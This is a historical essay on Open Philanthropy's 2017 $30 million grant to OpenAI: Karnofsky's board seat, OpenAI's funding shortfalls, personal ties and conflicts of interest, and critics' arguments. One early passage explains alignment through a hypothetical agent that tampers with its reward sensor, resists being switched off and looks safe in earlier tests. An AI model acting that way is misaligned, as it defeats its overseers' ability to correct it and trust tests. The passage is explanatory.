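# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and the place of OpenAI's safety team, 2016 to 2019

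## OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and how a funder can influence research

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include preventing global catastrophes, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI already employed researchers who worked on making AI systems safe. It is hard to establish whether the money and the board seat changed what OpenAI did, largely because the two organisations agreed on so much beforehand.

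### The laboratory and its pledge

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. On 24 June he sent Musk a plan. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk replied "Agree on all" the same evening.

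Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna were the main donors behind Open Philanthropy. Altman had therefore thought of involving one of its main donors almost two years before the grant, and half a year before OpenAI existed. But the email is not evidence that Moskovitz had agreed to serve or even knew of the plan. By November Altman was proposing a different board, with himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever on it and two outsiders to be added later.

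In its launch announcement on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The founders promised to encourage publication and to share any patents with the world. They said less about safety, and the surviving texts of the announcement differ on it. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's own site lacks the word "safely".

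OpenAI also announced that nine backers, among them Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business, had "committed $1 billion", and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Moskovitz was not among the nine. Brockman and Altman had originally planned to raise $100 million. In November, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and that he would cover whatever others didn't give.

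Most of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI never arrived. In a reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In a second statement that December, OpenAI (2024) gave the cash total as $137 million, less than 14% of the pledge. It also reported computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. The shortfall matters for judging Open Philanthropy's leverage, because its $30 million grant was 3% of the sum OpenAI had advertised but, if the $137 million includes the whole grant, more than a fifth of the cash OpenAI received as a charity.

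That charity, OpenAI Inc., employed the researchers until 2019, when its leaders created OpenAI LP and most of the staff moved there. OpenAI LP was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors' returns were limited and the nonprofit's board kept control. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings that Fortune (2026) examined. The nonprofit still exists as the OpenAI Foundation.

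### Open Philanthropy and its turn to AI

In 2011 Tuna and Moskovitz were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and sought advice from GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the meeting led to a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to study which problems a very rich donor should work on. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019, and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and in 2017 the money came mainly from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy was not yet a separate organisation when it recommended the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, dated its legal separation from GiveWell to 1 June of that year.

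Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, was at first sceptical about the risks of advanced AI, as he recounted in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007 he met people who worried about them and who pointed him to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation, then under another name, that studied the problem. He found the topic fascinating but assumed that if the real experts ignored it, they must have strong arguments against it. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI. He then moved to San Francisco, got to know people in machine learning, and began to suspect that their colleagues had not engaged with the question. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which in Karnofsky's view made much the same case as MIRI. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it drew a good deal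 of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, publicly agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". After a conference in early 2015, Karnofsky stopped believing that there were strong counterarguments he had yet to hear.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated it with a program that learns to play Atari games. The program treats the score as its reward and becomes very good at raising it. A much more capable system, no longer confined to a game, could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and then keep anyone from switching the system off or undoing the change. This is formally a correct solution, but it might appear only once the system had enough skill and enough access to the world, so the system could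 look safe in every earlier test.

Such worries are the focus of existential-risk philanthropy, which aims to lower the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Karnofsky's acquaintances had shown him Bostrom's argument that lowering these risks is the most promising way to do good. Open Philanthropy used a somewhat broader category, "global catastrophic risks", and needed a reason to rank AI near the top of it.

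The reason was a forecast in Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. It defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Systems that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology with that much impact would qualify, as would systems that could do, at similar cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs. Karnofsky found expert surveys close to useless because most respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were also close friends, and he conceded that they were not a representative sample.

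Open Philanthropy judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky's forecast made the importance of AI risk easy to argue. He thought a catastrophic accident unlikely overall, but misuse or an accident could do damage on a scale that no other cause on his list approached. The cause also looked neglected, because there was little overlap between the people who studied the risks and those with much experience in mainstream machine learning. Musk was the only other large private funder Karnofsky could name, and Musk was by then putting his effort and money into OpenAI. Karnofsky's main doubt had been tractability. He changed his mind because 20 years no longer seemed too far off to plan for, and because his advisors and others could now list technical problems that researchers could start on.

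In the spring of 2016, he announced that Open Philanthropy would make a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on any other focus area, measured in senior staff time. He was not sure it would find any very large funding opportunities in 2016. He also warned that his closest advisors and the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, might have become an echo chamber for him. The OpenAI grant followed about ten months later.

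### Selection, steering, legitimacy and votes

Selection and steering are two ways a funder can get the research it wants. In selection, the funder gives money to people who already do that work. For example, a reader might subscribe to a local newspaper because it sends a reporter to the county court every week, but the reporter would have been there anyway. Steering changes what a funded group would otherwise have done, as when a donor offers to pay a reporter's salary and in return the editor moves the reporter from football to the court.

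Selection can still make a difference, since enough subscriptions will pay for a second court reporter. But when someone who likes court reports pays a newspaper that prints them, only a person who knows what the editor had planned can tell whether the reader selected the newspaper or influenced it. Similarly, OpenAI's research on alignment after March 2017 is not in itself a sign of influence, because one also has to know what the same researchers were doing, or meant to do, before then.

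Open Philanthropy had both selection and steering in mind. Karnofsky described selection in 2016, when he wrote that philanthropists who want a field to grow must be willing to back groups for their leadership and mission, without waiting for a plan with immediate results. His list of promising technical problems from the same year already included an approach from the blog posts of Paul Christiano, who by the time of the grant was both an OpenAI researcher and an advisor to Open Philanthropy. The language of 2017 is closer to steering. On its public page about the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) promised to ask later whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The standard for renewing the grant was looser, and OpenAI could have met it without changing anything. It was enough if OpenAI appeared to be a significant force for reducing AI risk, "and/or"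 if Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

Funding also confers legitimacy. Karnofsky had experienced the effect of endorsements himself. For years, his best reason for ignoring MIRI's arguments had been its lack of impressive endorsements, and Russell's agreement with Bostrom helped to remove that reason. A safety group inside a leading laboratory, backed by a serious funder, might similarly reassure a young researcher who feared that colleagues would find the subject silly. Open Philanthropy gave this as one of its aims. The effect would be mostly on people outside OpenAI, so OpenAI's own output is a poor measure of it.

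A board seat works differently because a director doesn't need to persuade researchers. With enough votes, directors can block a merger, a release or a change of legal form whatever the staff think. Altman wanted the board to have real power, and in November 2015 he told Musk that the bylaws would require its consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. But Karnofsky had only one vote, and by March 2019 he was one of eight directors. Many decisions, such as which experiment to run next, also never reach a board. On the other hand, executives who expect a director to object may drop a proposal before anyone writes it down, leaving almost no record of the director's influence.

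### The evidence, and a lawsuit that supplied much of it

Open Philanthropy's grant page is the best source for the funder's reasons. Open Philanthropy published it in March 2017, before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. But the funder's staff wrote it for the public, OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication, and Open Philanthropy said that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". The page records what the funder hoped for, and evidence of what came of those hopes has to come from other sources.

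Much of the private record is public only because Musk went to court. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. On 18 May, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the statute of limitations, the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to stay a charity.

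The emails among those exhibits are valuable because people wrote them to get something done that week, not to explain themselves later. They include Altman's list of five governors and Musk's advice about the billion dollars, without which the launch announcement would badly mislead. But the parties to a lawsuit choose what to quote. OpenAI answered one of Musk's filings by showing his quotations in blue within the longer meeting notes they came from, and then added its own emphasis in red. The correspondents are mainly Musk, the other founders and Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis, and the safety researchers come up mostly when Altman or someone else mentions them. Karnofsky's view of the plans for a for-profit company comes from a message in which Zilis told Musk what Altman had told her.

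Published research is the best evidence for checking whether Open Philanthropy steered OpenAI's work, because it has dates and lists of authors. A paper or blog post from 2016 can prove that a researcher held an idea before Open Philanthropy's money came. Publications are much weaker evidence of motive, because authors seldom explain why their managers let them pursue a project, and projects that managers turned down usually produce no paper.

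Later recollections fill some of those gaps, but they are most useful where a document from the time agrees with them. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in May 2026 about a staff meeting in February 2018 at which he had challenged Musk's wish to race towards human-level AI. He said that Musk called him a jackass and that Dario Amodei afterwards gave him a golden trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". His account illustrates how some of the staff felt, but he gave it eight years after the event and had a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. Musk also had an interest to protect. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he grew visibly irritated when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had backed away from his early commitment to fund the laboratory.

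### Main events, 2015 to 2019

- 24 June 2015: Altman proposes Moskovitz to Musk as one of five people to govern a future AI laboratory.
- 11 December 2015: OpenAI announces itself as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges.
- 6 May 2016: Karnofsky explains the idea of transformative AI and says that AI risk will be a major priority for Open Philanthropy.
- June 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda for technical safety research, appears.
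- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces its grant to OpenAI and Karnofsky's place on the board.
- 1 June 2017: Open Philanthropy separates legally from GiveWell.
- 20 September 2017: Musk breaks off talks with the other founders about a for-profit OpenAI.
- February 2018: Musk leaves the board; OpenAI names new donors and says that he will go on giving money and advice.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of the principles it means to follow.
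- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces the capped-profit company OpenAI LP.
- Later in 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in the new company.

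## The March 2017 grant: terms, reasons and personal ties

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The money was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work and did not have to spend any on safety research. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, listed the same terms on its website.

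### What OpenAI asked for

By Open Philanthropy's account, OpenAI first approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leadership. They also consulted other AI laboratories, safety groups, and their own technical advisors, who were researchers employed elsewhere. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz remembered that Altman was keen for Open Philanthropy to join but relaxed about whether it did. Neither account includes the amount OpenAI wanted for safety research or how it would have spent the money.

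A grant earmarked for safety research adds research only if it pays for people whom the laboratory would not otherwise have hired. If a laboratory already plans to employ five safety researchers and a donor pays their salaries, the laboratory still employs the same five and has that much more to spend on everything else. General support has the plainer drawback that it also pays for a laboratory's other work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work in early 2017 was on advancing the state of the art in AI, so most of the $30 million probably paid for that.

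It isn't clear when the talks began. Moskovitz went back to messages from 2016 when he wrote about the grant, and Karnofsky also dated it to 2016 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. The formal recommendation probably came later, because Open Philanthropy counted the $30 million in its total for 2017. But Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that months often passed between recommending a grant and announcing it. So a project that OpenAI began in the winter of 2016–17 could have started before the announcement but during the talks.

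### Why a partnership

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI. It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to industry groups that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought such groups would be essential for three reasons. People who wanted to do technical safety research would need a good place to do it, especially if industry gained ground on universities. The groups could also make safety a respectable subject, and they would help shape the policy discussion if transformative AI began to look close.

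Open Philanthropy thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, currently fitted this description. A third company, Vicarious, might have fitted too, but it published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident. (Moskovitz has mentioned that he sat on Vicarious's board, though not when.)

OpenAI made this list despite its small size. In July 2017, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever told Musk that it had 55 staff and 600 graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train AI systems. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 processors and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. Open Philanthropy did not discuss either of these much richer groups, presumably because it thought they lacked the explicit aim of building transformative AI. Its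 view of OpenAI's talent has some indirect support. On the day OpenAI launched in 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join.

Open Philanthropy hoped that close involvement with such a laboratory would increase the amount of safety work both there and elsewhere. Elsewhere, the increase would come from greater legitimacy for safety work and better jobs for researchers who wanted to concentrate on it. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn more about the field, meet its leading researchers and be better placed to promote its own ideas. The grant could achieve these last aims even if OpenAI did not change, which makes the spending easier to defend but makes it harder to judge whether the partnership influenced OpenAI.

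Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI a good partner partly because it found OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with itself, although it thought the two organisations had started from different assumptions. OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI broadly when it launched. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for example if someone needed to keep a major breakthrough secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By March 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the second view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, though it expected that some might arise later. It also mentioned the practical advantages that both organisations were in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other.

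Agreement makes a partnership easier to run, but it also leaves a new director with less to change. If OpenAI's leaders already cared about the risks, Karnofsky's main use might have been to make sure they still did as the organisation grew. It would be hard to show that he had done this, because there would be no change to observe.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings, which is a lot of time for an outside director who was also running another organisation. He expected to argue for more work on alignment, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups that studied the risks, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy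 funded too.

Open Philanthropy called these aims preliminary. It announced no target for the number of safety researchers or safety's share of the budget, and no promise by OpenAI to publish anything. The third aim would hardly have required a new director, since OpenAI mostly did basic research. Any effect is more likely to be found in alignment and policy, although OpenAI already had people interested in both.

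### Short timelines and the size of the bet

The grant was far larger than Open Philanthropy's earlier grants in the field. Karnofsky put its total grants on AI risk in 2016 at about $11 million. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, he put the 2017 total at about $40 million, three quarters of which went to OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised and offered some explanation, including its general willingness to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large success. Karnofsky described this approach to an audience that December, as transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018). His example was the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of research on improved crops, which many people credit with saving more than a billion people from starvation. With successes that large, he said, it would be fine to try ten things and have one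 work.

The more specific argument concerned timing. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. At 10%, a benefit that arises only in that case must be ten times as large as a certain one to have the same expected value. Open Philanthropy had two reasons to think that a grant to OpenAI might do much more good if transformative AI came early. It expected work on AI risk to matter much more in that case, and it thought OpenAI was then fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk and did no frontier research.

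Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan well more than ten years ahead. A grant for one line of safety research is a bet that a particular problem will matter. A relationship with a leading laboratory would help Open Philanthropy understand and react to many different situations. It said that much of its other AI funding had a similar purpose, because it was trying to build a field and a culture able to respond to whatever happened.

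Open Philanthropy's forecast that OpenAI would matter has held up well. By 2026, Axios reported, the company was valued at $852 billion. But for the grant to work as Open Philanthropy hoped, OpenAI also had to listen to Karnofsky, and his advice had to be good. Open Philanthropy said much less about why a minority director could influence OpenAI than about why the company would matter. It also did not explain why it chose $30 million rather than, say, $10 million. Critics have since attacked the price and argued that the money may have sped up AI development.

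### What $30 million meant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grant was about 22% of what the nonprofit raised, based on the totals OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk. Readers can check those totals against OpenAI's tax filings, which are collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | $10 million as a share of contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | (before the grant) |
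| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |

Contributions to OpenAI over the four years totalled $130.5 million, and the grant made up 23% of that. One year's instalment was nearly as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2016.

The last column is based on three equal annual payments, but Open Philanthropy may have paid differently. In *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 filing, OpenAI explained that an unnamed donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 but that the money had arrived only in 2018. That sum equals the last two instalments of Open Philanthropy's grant, and an accountant would record a three-year grant in much this way if the donor paid the first instalment in 2017 and the other two early, in 2018. In that case Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of OpenAI's contributions in 2018 and none in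 2019. But $20 million is a round number, and another donor could have pledged it.

Two other sources of money were larger in 2017. One was YC Org, a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, which gave OpenAI about $16 million in general support in its 2017 tax year, according to the charity database Cause IQ. The other was Musk, OpenAI's biggest backer at the time. He testified that he had given roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent for the office, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. (Some of his money may have reached OpenAI through other charities, so these amounts could overlap.)

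The Associated Press reported that Musk gave money to OpenAI from December 2015 to May 2017, so his giving ended about two months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. OpenAI says Musk withheld funding during negotiations over a for-profit company later that year, and that Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and running costs. Open Philanthropy generally disliked supplying too much of any group's budget, but when it decided on the grant, it could describe OpenAI as having significant other sources of money and was comfortable with its own share. Within months OpenAI had lost its largest donor, and $10 million a year probably mattered more to it than anyone had expected.

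The figures do not quite add up. OpenAI reported $47 million in contributions for 2016 and 2017 together. Musk's $38 million would leave only $9 million for all other donors, but Open Philanthropy's first instalment alone should have been $10 million. The rent may explain some of the difference, if OpenAI did not count it as a contribution.

The grant can also be measured in researchers. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that new recruits were getting offers of $175,000 in salary and a $125,000 annual bonus, or the equivalent of the bonus in stock. At $300,000 each, $10 million would pay 33 people for a year, and OpenAI had only 55 employees in July 2017. The actual number would be lower, because staff also need offices and computers, and the best-known researchers cost much more than $300,000. Sutskever received $1.9 million in 2016, and Dario Amodei, by then a research director, received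 $384,167 in 2018. OpenAI's expenses for 2017, divided by its headcount that July, come to about $520,000 per employee, and at that rate $10 million would cover 19 people.

Even 19 people would have been a very large safety group for the time. But the grant paid for OpenAI as a whole, and OpenAI's leaders had other uses for money. In the same July 2017 email, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million and running it over the next year another $5–6 million, which together was more than a full year of Open Philanthropy's money.

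### The shared house and the technical advisors

At the end of its public explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These relationships predated the grant, and most predated OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records an interview with Christiano about the risks of AI in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch. Open Philanthropy's notes of another conversation show that Amodei was already one of its scientific advisors when he worked at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. The link to Daniela Amodei seems to go back further. A comment under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, evidently by Moskovitz,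 thanks "Daniela" for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy funded a laboratory that had hired people whose judgement it already trusted, which fits selection better than steering.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties, so readers can discount its praise of OpenAI and can't fairly accuse it of hiding them. The disclosure doesn't show how the ties affected the decision. This uncertainty is greatest for Open Philanthropy's judgement that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met its description, because it said the judgement rested "in large part" on the views of its technical advisors. In public documents from 2016 and 2017 it named at least four of these advisors: Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of the four worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, and OpenAI's tax filing for 2019 lists Olah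 among its technical staff.

Open Philanthropy did not list the advisors it consulted about this grant, who may have included people other than Amodei and Christiano. Nor did it say whether those two gave an opinion on their own employer. They may have given no advice on the grant, or they may have supplied half the expert advice. OpenAI and DeepMind were both openly trying to build very general AI, so someone with no friends at either might well have chosen the same two. It is less clear that they would have been as confident about the character of OpenAI's leaders, or would have thought a weekly visit from Karnofsky worth $30 million.

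Karnofsky's part in the decision is also uncertain. In his review of 2016, he explained that when Open Philanthropy "recommended" a grant, a staff member had investigated and proposed it, and he and Tuna had approved it. If they followed the same procedure for OpenAI, Karnofsky approved the grant when he was going to join its board and marry the sister of one of its researchers. The disclosures do not mention any recusal. Open Philanthropy disclosed no such connection for Tuna, and she could presumably have refused the grant, but nobody has published an account of how she reached her view.

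A second conflict began when Karnofsky joined the board and became responsible for overseeing safety work at an organisation where Amodei, his future brother-in-law, was one of the leading safety researchers. Karnofsky was unpaid as a director in every year from 2017 to 2021, according to ProPublica's data. But a director in his position might find it awkward to conclude that Amodei's projects were going badly, or to side with a manager who wanted to cut them. In its filing for 2018, OpenAI reported that disinterested board members set the pay of officers and key employees, using data on comparable jobs. The only enforcement of its conflict-of-interest policy that it described was that the chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions.

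The same ties could have made Karnofsky a better director. He lived with two of the researchers and could hear about problems that never reached a board paper, and Open Philanthropy counted the existing friendships as a reason to expect good communication. But the ties also make it impossible to tell how much of his influence came from the grant and how much from living with the researchers. If Amodei changed his mind about a project after talking with Karnofsky, they might have had the same conversation without the $30 million.

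The disclosure also covered only the ties that existed when it was written. Daniela Amodei later worked at OpenAI and then helped to found Anthropic, a competing AI company that Dario Amodei leads. She and Karnofsky also married. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest funder is Open Philanthropy, later interviewed Karnofsky and mentioned in its notes that his wife was Anthropic's president and that this gave him conflicts of interest.

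### The promised reviews

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more deeply at the end of the three-year term, when it would consider renewal. Renewal did not depend on Karnofsky having made a difference. Open Philanthropy would look for concrete differences at OpenAI and also consider whether its own thinking had changed, so learning something would count as a result. It would also consider whether OpenAI was still among the few leading research groups, and how closely the two organisations agreed about the risks of advanced AI.

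Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any review of the grant. In his annual report on 2017, posted in March 2018, Karnofsky mentioned OpenAI only as an item of spending. He reported that staff had completed an internal "portfolio review" of the AI grants, covering their impact and the lessons learned, and that Open Philanthropy might later publish a summary. He described early signs of impact in criminal justice and farm animal welfare but none in AI. That is not surprising after one year, and he had warned that most grants would take several years to show any effect.

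The following April, Karnofsky (2019) did not mention OpenAI in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, although OpenAI had just created its capped-profit company. The criminal justice and farm animal teams had written new internal reviews, but Open Philanthropy had not published summaries of those either. It was only beginning to build a group that could assess its grants with some independence from the staff who had made them. Karnofsky hoped that by 2020 this group would have a much better idea of the impact of one or two portfolios, but he did not say which.

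The grant's three years ended in 2020. OpenAI's nonprofit received $2.7 million in contributions from all sources that year and less than $4,000 in each of the next two, so Open Philanthropy cannot have renewed the grant to the charity on anything like the original scale. Karnofsky still stayed on the board until 2021. It is unclear whether the original agreement set an end date for his seat, which he described to Patel as a seat "for a few years" at a crucial early time.

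In that interview he defended the grant, saying that much of its purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He thought this had brought benefits but did not name a decision it had changed. Moskovitz gave a little more detail in his forum comments, writing that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one director has changed, and that he was not sure how much he could share "for legal reasons".

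## The argument over the grant's price and its effect on AI progress

Within weeks of the grant's announcement, critics argued that Open Philanthropy had overpaid for one board seat and that OpenAI was the wrong kind of organisation to help. The argument started again years later, when OpenAI had become one of the leading AI companies and people could ask whether the $30 million had helped it get there.

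### What OpenAI wanted for the seat

Some people thought the board seat was a bargain, because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that donors had promised OpenAI. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Ben Hoffman (2017) argued instead that such a small share could hardly matter to OpenAI. He reasoned that OpenAI must have given up the seat for something else, and that the obvious candidate was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

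A commenter replied that nobody seemed to be treating the grant as an endorsement. Hoffman said he was worried about the following year. He thought someone new to the subject would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its work on AI safety, also funded MIRI, and had not spoken out about OpenAI's faults, and would take this for a consensus.

Hoffman's first premise was wrong. Another commenter pointed out at the time that the billion dollars had only been pledged, and most of it never arrived. The grant turned out to be more than a fifth of what the nonprofit raised. A laboratory that needs money has an ordinary reason to give a large donor a board seat, so the price alone is no longer evidence that OpenAI wanted an endorsement, though it may have wanted one too. But Hoffman had already argued that if the grant was large by OpenAI's standards, Open Philanthropy was substantially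 enlarging an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous.

Friendlier readers suggested that OpenAI would have given the board seat away but charged for it to make it easier to refuse other organisations, or that Open Philanthropy was paying for a secret project. Hoffman wouldn't consider secret plans, and he noticed that most of the friendlier explanations could be true only if someone had misled the public about the deal.

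Moskovitz disputed a different premise, that OpenAI gave up much by granting the board seat. He wrote that young companies normally give seats to their major investors, and that Altman had not behaved like someone selling a seat to close a deal. This is good evidence about Altman's manner, but it doesn't rule out Hoffman's explanation. If Altman didn't badly need the money and was glad to have Open Philanthropy involved anyway, he may have valued Karnofsky's advice, Open Philanthropy's reputation, or both.

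### Whether OpenAI made AI more dangerous

Earlier in April, Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* had argued that OpenAI was harmful, assuming that its research, like DeepMind's, was leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Hoffman's view, DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. With a credible rival close behind, it might skip some checks for fear that the rival would get there first, and the rival would hurry in response. This would be worst if AI began to improve itself faster than people could follow, because nobody would get a second try. OpenAI also published its results, which would help competitors who might care less about safety than either laboratory.

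Several readers objected that the field had never had only two competitors. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu all had AI groups older than OpenAI. One reader thought OpenAI had contributed far less to any arms race than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and caught the attention of scientists and officials in Asia.

Christiano, who had once shared a house with Hoffman, also replied, speaking only for himself. He agreed that, other things being equal, each additional group makes coordination harder, but thought a sufficiently well-meaning newcomer was nearly as likely to help as to harm. He asked what Hoffman would do in Musk's position if he believed that Google and DeepMind would probably act destructively. Christiano also thought OpenAI's openness had little effect on alignment, because future competitors would need hardware and researchers much more than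 results from 2017. But Christiano, who was himself working on alignment at OpenAI, conceded a few days after the grant became public that "today OpenAI is not investing much in alignment".

Christiano was right about the importance of hardware. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and others rushed to release competing products, and OpenAI has probably done more to speed up the race than most of Hoffman's readers expected. Still, OpenAI was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so the funder is responsible only for whatever its support added.

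### Other safety groups

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was on the path to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked directly on aligning superintelligent AI.

The grant probably didn't take much money from other groups working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave them almost as much in 2017 as in 2016, by Karnofsky's totals. It might have given them more without the OpenAI grant, but it was not short of money. Sarah Constantin, commenting under Hoffman's essay, noted that Open Philanthropy had encouraged Good Ventures not to spend its endowment quickly. Karnofsky's time was scarcer, as Hoffman pointed out, and visits to OpenAI took up some of it.

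Constantin was more worried about what people would come to mean by "AI safety". She thought the grant would persuade technical people that making machine-learning systems behave was the whole problem, when she considered it the easy part. She expected the rest to require new fields of mathematics or computer science. Machine-learning researchers had a strong incentive to disagree, because if she was wrong, they could work on safety without giving up a conventional career. Christiano answered that MIRI's researchers thought his approach was impossible, not easy. He gave it roughly even odds of working, and thought people should try the easy approaches extensively before rallying the field behind a very hard one.

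Another commenter, Jeffrey Ladish, saw an advantage in the same connection with ordinary AI research. He thought the people who build very advanced AI would have to take safety seriously, and that they were more likely to listen to a group that had made real advances than to MIRI. Open Philanthropy similarly hoped that a leading laboratory would make safety work respectable. Most technical safety research now concerns machine-learning systems, as Constantin feared. But AI as a whole also shifted toward machine learning, so one grant is unlikely to have caused the change.

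### The runway argument

The later objection is that the grant lengthened the time OpenAI could operate before its money ran out, which gave it more chances to produce the striking results that attract large investors. On this view, the grant sped up both the research it paid for and everything OpenAI later did with investors' money.

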